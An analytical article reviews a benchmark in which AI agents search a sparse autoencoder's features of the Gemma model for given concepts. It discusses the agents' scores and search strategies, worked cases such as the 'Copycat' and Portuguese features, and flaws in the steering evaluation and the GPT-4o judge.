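| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are less than a point apart, and their scores vary by up to two points between runs, so their order means little. Kimi K3 is 19.7 points behind the reference. Steering accounts for 9.2 of those points, rank for 8.6 and selectivity for 2.0.

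Luck in the search explains part of the steering gap. Agents submitted the same feature in all three attempts on only 20% to 55% of tasks. Counting only each task's best attempt raises Grok 4.6's steering score from 31.47 to 46.00, still well below the reference.

Steering was especially hard on the language tasks. Average steering scores on them ranged from 3.2 for GPT-5.5 to 28.3 for Grok 4.6, while Kimi K3 reached 45.0 on the professional topics.

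### More searching did not bring better results

The agents worked very differently. The table shows averages per investigation, with the agents in order of overall score.

| Agent | Searches for candidates | Tests of named candidates | Texts written | Features tested | Searched again after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 62% |
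| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.2 | 13.5 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8 | 5.2 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.5 | 4.6 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 63% |

Across the ten agents, overall score has a rank correlation of −0.21 with the number of texts written and 0.16 with the number of features tested. With so few agents, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Kimi K3 came first, writing about a third as many texts as GPT-5.6 Sol and rarely going back for more candidates. GLM-5.2 worked in much the same way and came ninth.

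The agents usually came across the reference feature. In 60 investigations, Claude Opus 5 submitted the reference 25 times, tested it but chose another feature 27 times, and saw it in a list without testing it five times. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted it 24 times, but in 21 other investigations it never tested the reference even though the search had returned it. So when Opus 5 missed the reference, it had usually already collected evidence about it and decided on another feature. Some of those decisions were reasonable, because the reference is not always the best feature.

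### The feature that activated on "Copycat"

The cat task has the clearest example of a good test. Claude Opus 5's candidate, feature 19127, was the most active feature in the dictionary on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill. The agent then wrote texts containing the letters "cat" but no animal, and compared the candidate with the reference, feature 62610.

| Text | Feature 19127 | Reference feature |
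|---|---|---|
| A cat on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Opus 5 rejected the candidate and submitted the reference. It also compared another feature that responded strongly to whiskers and pouncing (43.83) but weakly to purring and tortoiseshell markings (5.49, compared with 45.92 for the reference). An agent that submitted the top result of its first search would have chosen feature 19127.

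Tan and colleagues conclude that feature 19127 detects the letters "cat", but other measurements in their paper make this doubtful. In the Portuguese task, which also uses layer 9, Kimi K3 measured a feature with the same number at 35.33 on an English passage about a trip to the market and at 39.75 on a Spanish translation. Neither passage contains "cat". If the two tasks share one dictionary, as the benchmark's design implies, the feature responds to a wide range of text. Opus 5 was right to reject it, but testing a sentence unrelated to cats in spelling or meaning would have given it a better reason.

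### Ten agents submit six Portuguese features

The paper follows one attempt at the Portuguese task in detail. The appendix lists every submission, and only Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature. The main text can be read as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found it too.

| Feature | Submitted by | Portuguese sentences that activate it (of 8) | Highest activation on a control | Steering |
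|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (reference) | Kimi K3 | 8 | 13.0 | 85.00 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 1.9 | 88.75 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 9.4 | 84.38 |
| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 4.5 | 0.00 |
| 114418 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.00 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 4.6 | 0.00 |

The three features that respond to every Portuguese sentence make Gemma answer in Portuguese, while the three that miss at least one leave it answering in English. Six features are too few to establish a rule, but an agent can check whether a feature responds to every sentence with the command it has.

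Claude Opus 5 submitted feature 114418 as its Portuguese feature, although its own test showed the feature was more active on English. It had written the same passage about a trip to the bakery in three languages and measured the feature at 4.50 on the English version, 3.81 on the Portuguese and 1.19 on the Spanish. On the evaluation texts, the feature was inactive on two of the eight Portuguese sentences, which pushed its average rank above 32,000 and its Rank score down to 0.08. The feature won only 68 of the 96 pairs, for an Activation score of 41.7, and Opus 5's overall score was 13.9.

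GPT-5.6 Sol tested whether features responded to different kinds of Portuguese text. Feature 68458, which three other agents submitted, activated at 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings but at zero on a request to book a restaurant table. Sol's final choice activated on both, at 7.04 and 6.62. Sol found it only after asking for the top 500 features, because it was not among the 80 most active on any of the eight Portuguese passages in the first search. When Sol extended a thank-you phrase step by step from one word to a long sentence, the feature's activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. A bare list of Portuguese words gave 2.58, so the feature seems to respond more to connected Portuguese text than to single words.

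### GLM-5.2 misreads a good test

GLM-5.2's search for a feature about clinical symptoms also included well-designed controls. They ruled out three candidates:

- One responded to hospital administration and pharmacology as strongly as to symptoms.
- One responded to a headache but not to a sore throat.
- One responded more to a customer complaining about a damaged product than to a patient.

GLM-5.2 then tested a fourth candidate, which responded to both the headache and the sore throat and much less to those controls. GLM-5.2 also wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who doesn't smoke and has no drug allergies, and the candidate's activation on this text was 70.25. GLM-5.2 treated this as negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which seems to respond to the format of clinical notes. When the evaluator steered with the feature and asked Gemma to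 introduce itself, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

In both Opus 5's Portuguese search and GLM-5.2's symptom search, the agent wrote a text that exposed the problem and saw the result, but drew the wrong conclusion. Writing more texts would not have helped. An automatic check that flags any control with a higher activation than the target texts would have caught Opus 5's mistake.

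### Selective features that do not steer

The steering scores are weak evidence about whether agents can test causes, because the agents' command reports only activations. An agent couldn't steer Gemma by adding a candidate's direction, or even list the tokens that the candidate promotes, so it had to guess which features would change the output.

Activations are a poor guide to how well a feature steers a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on its top logit-lens tokens. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the feature makes the model write. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

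Whole dictionaries show a similar pattern. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared SAEs for the same model and found only a weak link between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered (Kendall's τ of about 0.30). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair would also steer better about 65% of the time.

SAEScientist-Bench accepts only one feature per task, which may also be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer, and suggested also using related features into which the SAE had split the concept.

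Results from DAFI, the agent that labels both what activates a feature and what it promotes, show how much it can help to use evidence about the output. Liu and colleagues took 500 pairs of a concept and a feature from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and had a language model use DAFI's labels and scores to judge which features would steer well. They then measured steering quality as they kept more or fewer of the pairs. Selection with DAFI did 23.2% better on this measure than no selection, and 30.5% better than selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. These figures imply that selection by the output score did about 6% worse than no selection, so the output score's advantage may depend on the model and the test.

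The evaluator's choice of steering strength may also have hurt the agents. Each reference feature has a strength that the researchers fixed in advance. For any other feature, the evaluator tries strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's on five practice prompts. If all of these produce broken text, it tries lower strengths, but it never tries higher ones. Some features need much more strength than others. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 features related to refusal at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points ranged from 2 to 10, and 12 features never raised it that much. Features whose directions lay close to many others needed less strength. A feature that needs twice the reference's strength would therefore look ineffective in SAEScientist-Bench, although that strength might also have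 broken the text.

Even successful steering often broke the answers. On 13 tasks where every agent submitted a feature other than the reference at least once, between 21% and 32% of the answers steered with those features were broken. The Steering score does not penalize broken answers.

### When the reference is not the best feature

The benchmark assumes that each concept has one best feature, but several results contradict this. For real estate listings, three agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3) made a total of nine attempts and never submitted the reference feature. They chose feature 17219 seven times and feature 84434 once.

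| Real estate feature | AUROC | Steering score | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.000 | 39.4 | not reported |
| 17219 | 0.917 | 90.0 | 32.5% |
| 84434 | 1.000 | 94.4 | 52.5% |

Both features steered more than twice as strongly as the reference, and feature 84434 separated the texts just as well. Agents that rejected it did so because it also responded to advertisements for things other than homes.

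In the tax filing task at layer 9, Claude Opus 5 measured the reference feature at 0.90 on a text about Form 4868, which Americans use to ask for more time to file. Another feature reached 46.75 on the same text and only 1.12 on a control text about local property tax. Form 4868 is clearly part of tax filing, so the reference was the worse feature on this text.

The Portuguese reference feature also looks less selective outside the evaluation texts. Sol measured it at 33.67 on an English description of the Portuguese language and 20.96 on a Portuguese passage. Claude Opus 4.8 found that it responded more to a French text about Brazil (45.58) than to Portuguese (10.02). Kimi K3 tested it on an English text about Portugal's beaches and wine, got zero, and submitted it. Sol had better evidence and chose a cleaner feature that steered slightly better, but it scored 64.24 to Kimi K3's 95.

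The Rank score causes this difference. It rewards a feature for being among the most active in the dictionary, and a clean feature with modest activations can rank several hundred places lower. Averaging only the Activation and Steering scores would put Sol's Portuguese feature ahead of the reference, 94.4 to 92.5. Across all 20 tasks, Sol would move from seventh place to fifth and trail Kimi K3 by 1.5 points instead of 8.5. The reference features would still lead every agent by more than 16 points because of their Steering scores.

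Prominence is worth measuring in some form, since a feature that barely activates on its concept may play little part in how the model handles that concept. But with this formula, a feature's score also depends on how high the reference ranks. A feature with an average rank of 30 scores 50 if the reference averages 10, and 6.5 if the reference averages 1.

### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o sees the three answers to each instruction in shuffled order, without knowing which is which, and rates them twice. It gives separate marks for how strongly an answer expresses the concept and how well it follows the instruction. The printed answers for the Portuguese task suggest that it often mixed the two:

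- For Sol's feature, the two marks were identical on 19 of the 20 instructions.
- Sol's feature made Gemma explain HTTP requests in Portuguese, but the answer got only 2.5 out of 4 for being Portuguese. A similar answer from the reference feature got 4.
- Asked for a four-line poem, Gemma wrote four fluent English lines when steered with Gemini 3.8 Flash's feature. GPT-4o gave this 0 for following the instruction. With Claude Opus 4.8's feature, Gemma wrote eleven repetitive lines in Portuguese and got 4.

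A steering difference of a few points, such as Sol's 88.75 against the reference's 85.00, is therefore too small to interpret. The difference between these features and the ones that scored zero is much too large for the judge to have caused. Rating everything twice with the same model doesn't remove any bias that model has, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding other judges and human checks.

### One model, two layers and one moment

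All the tasks use one target model and SAEs at two of its layers, so the results may not carry over to other models or dictionaries. The benchmark also tests the ability to search a dictionary, which some researchers may come to need less. Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron labels, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a dictionary, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

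Stronger models have come out since September, and there is some reason to expect them to score higher. For four of the agents, Tan and colleagues compared the benchmark's overall score with a general measure of model ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance one time in six. The index's correlation with the Steering score was only 0.4. A new run could also give the agents a steering command, which would show whether they can find features that change the output when they are able to check for that effect.
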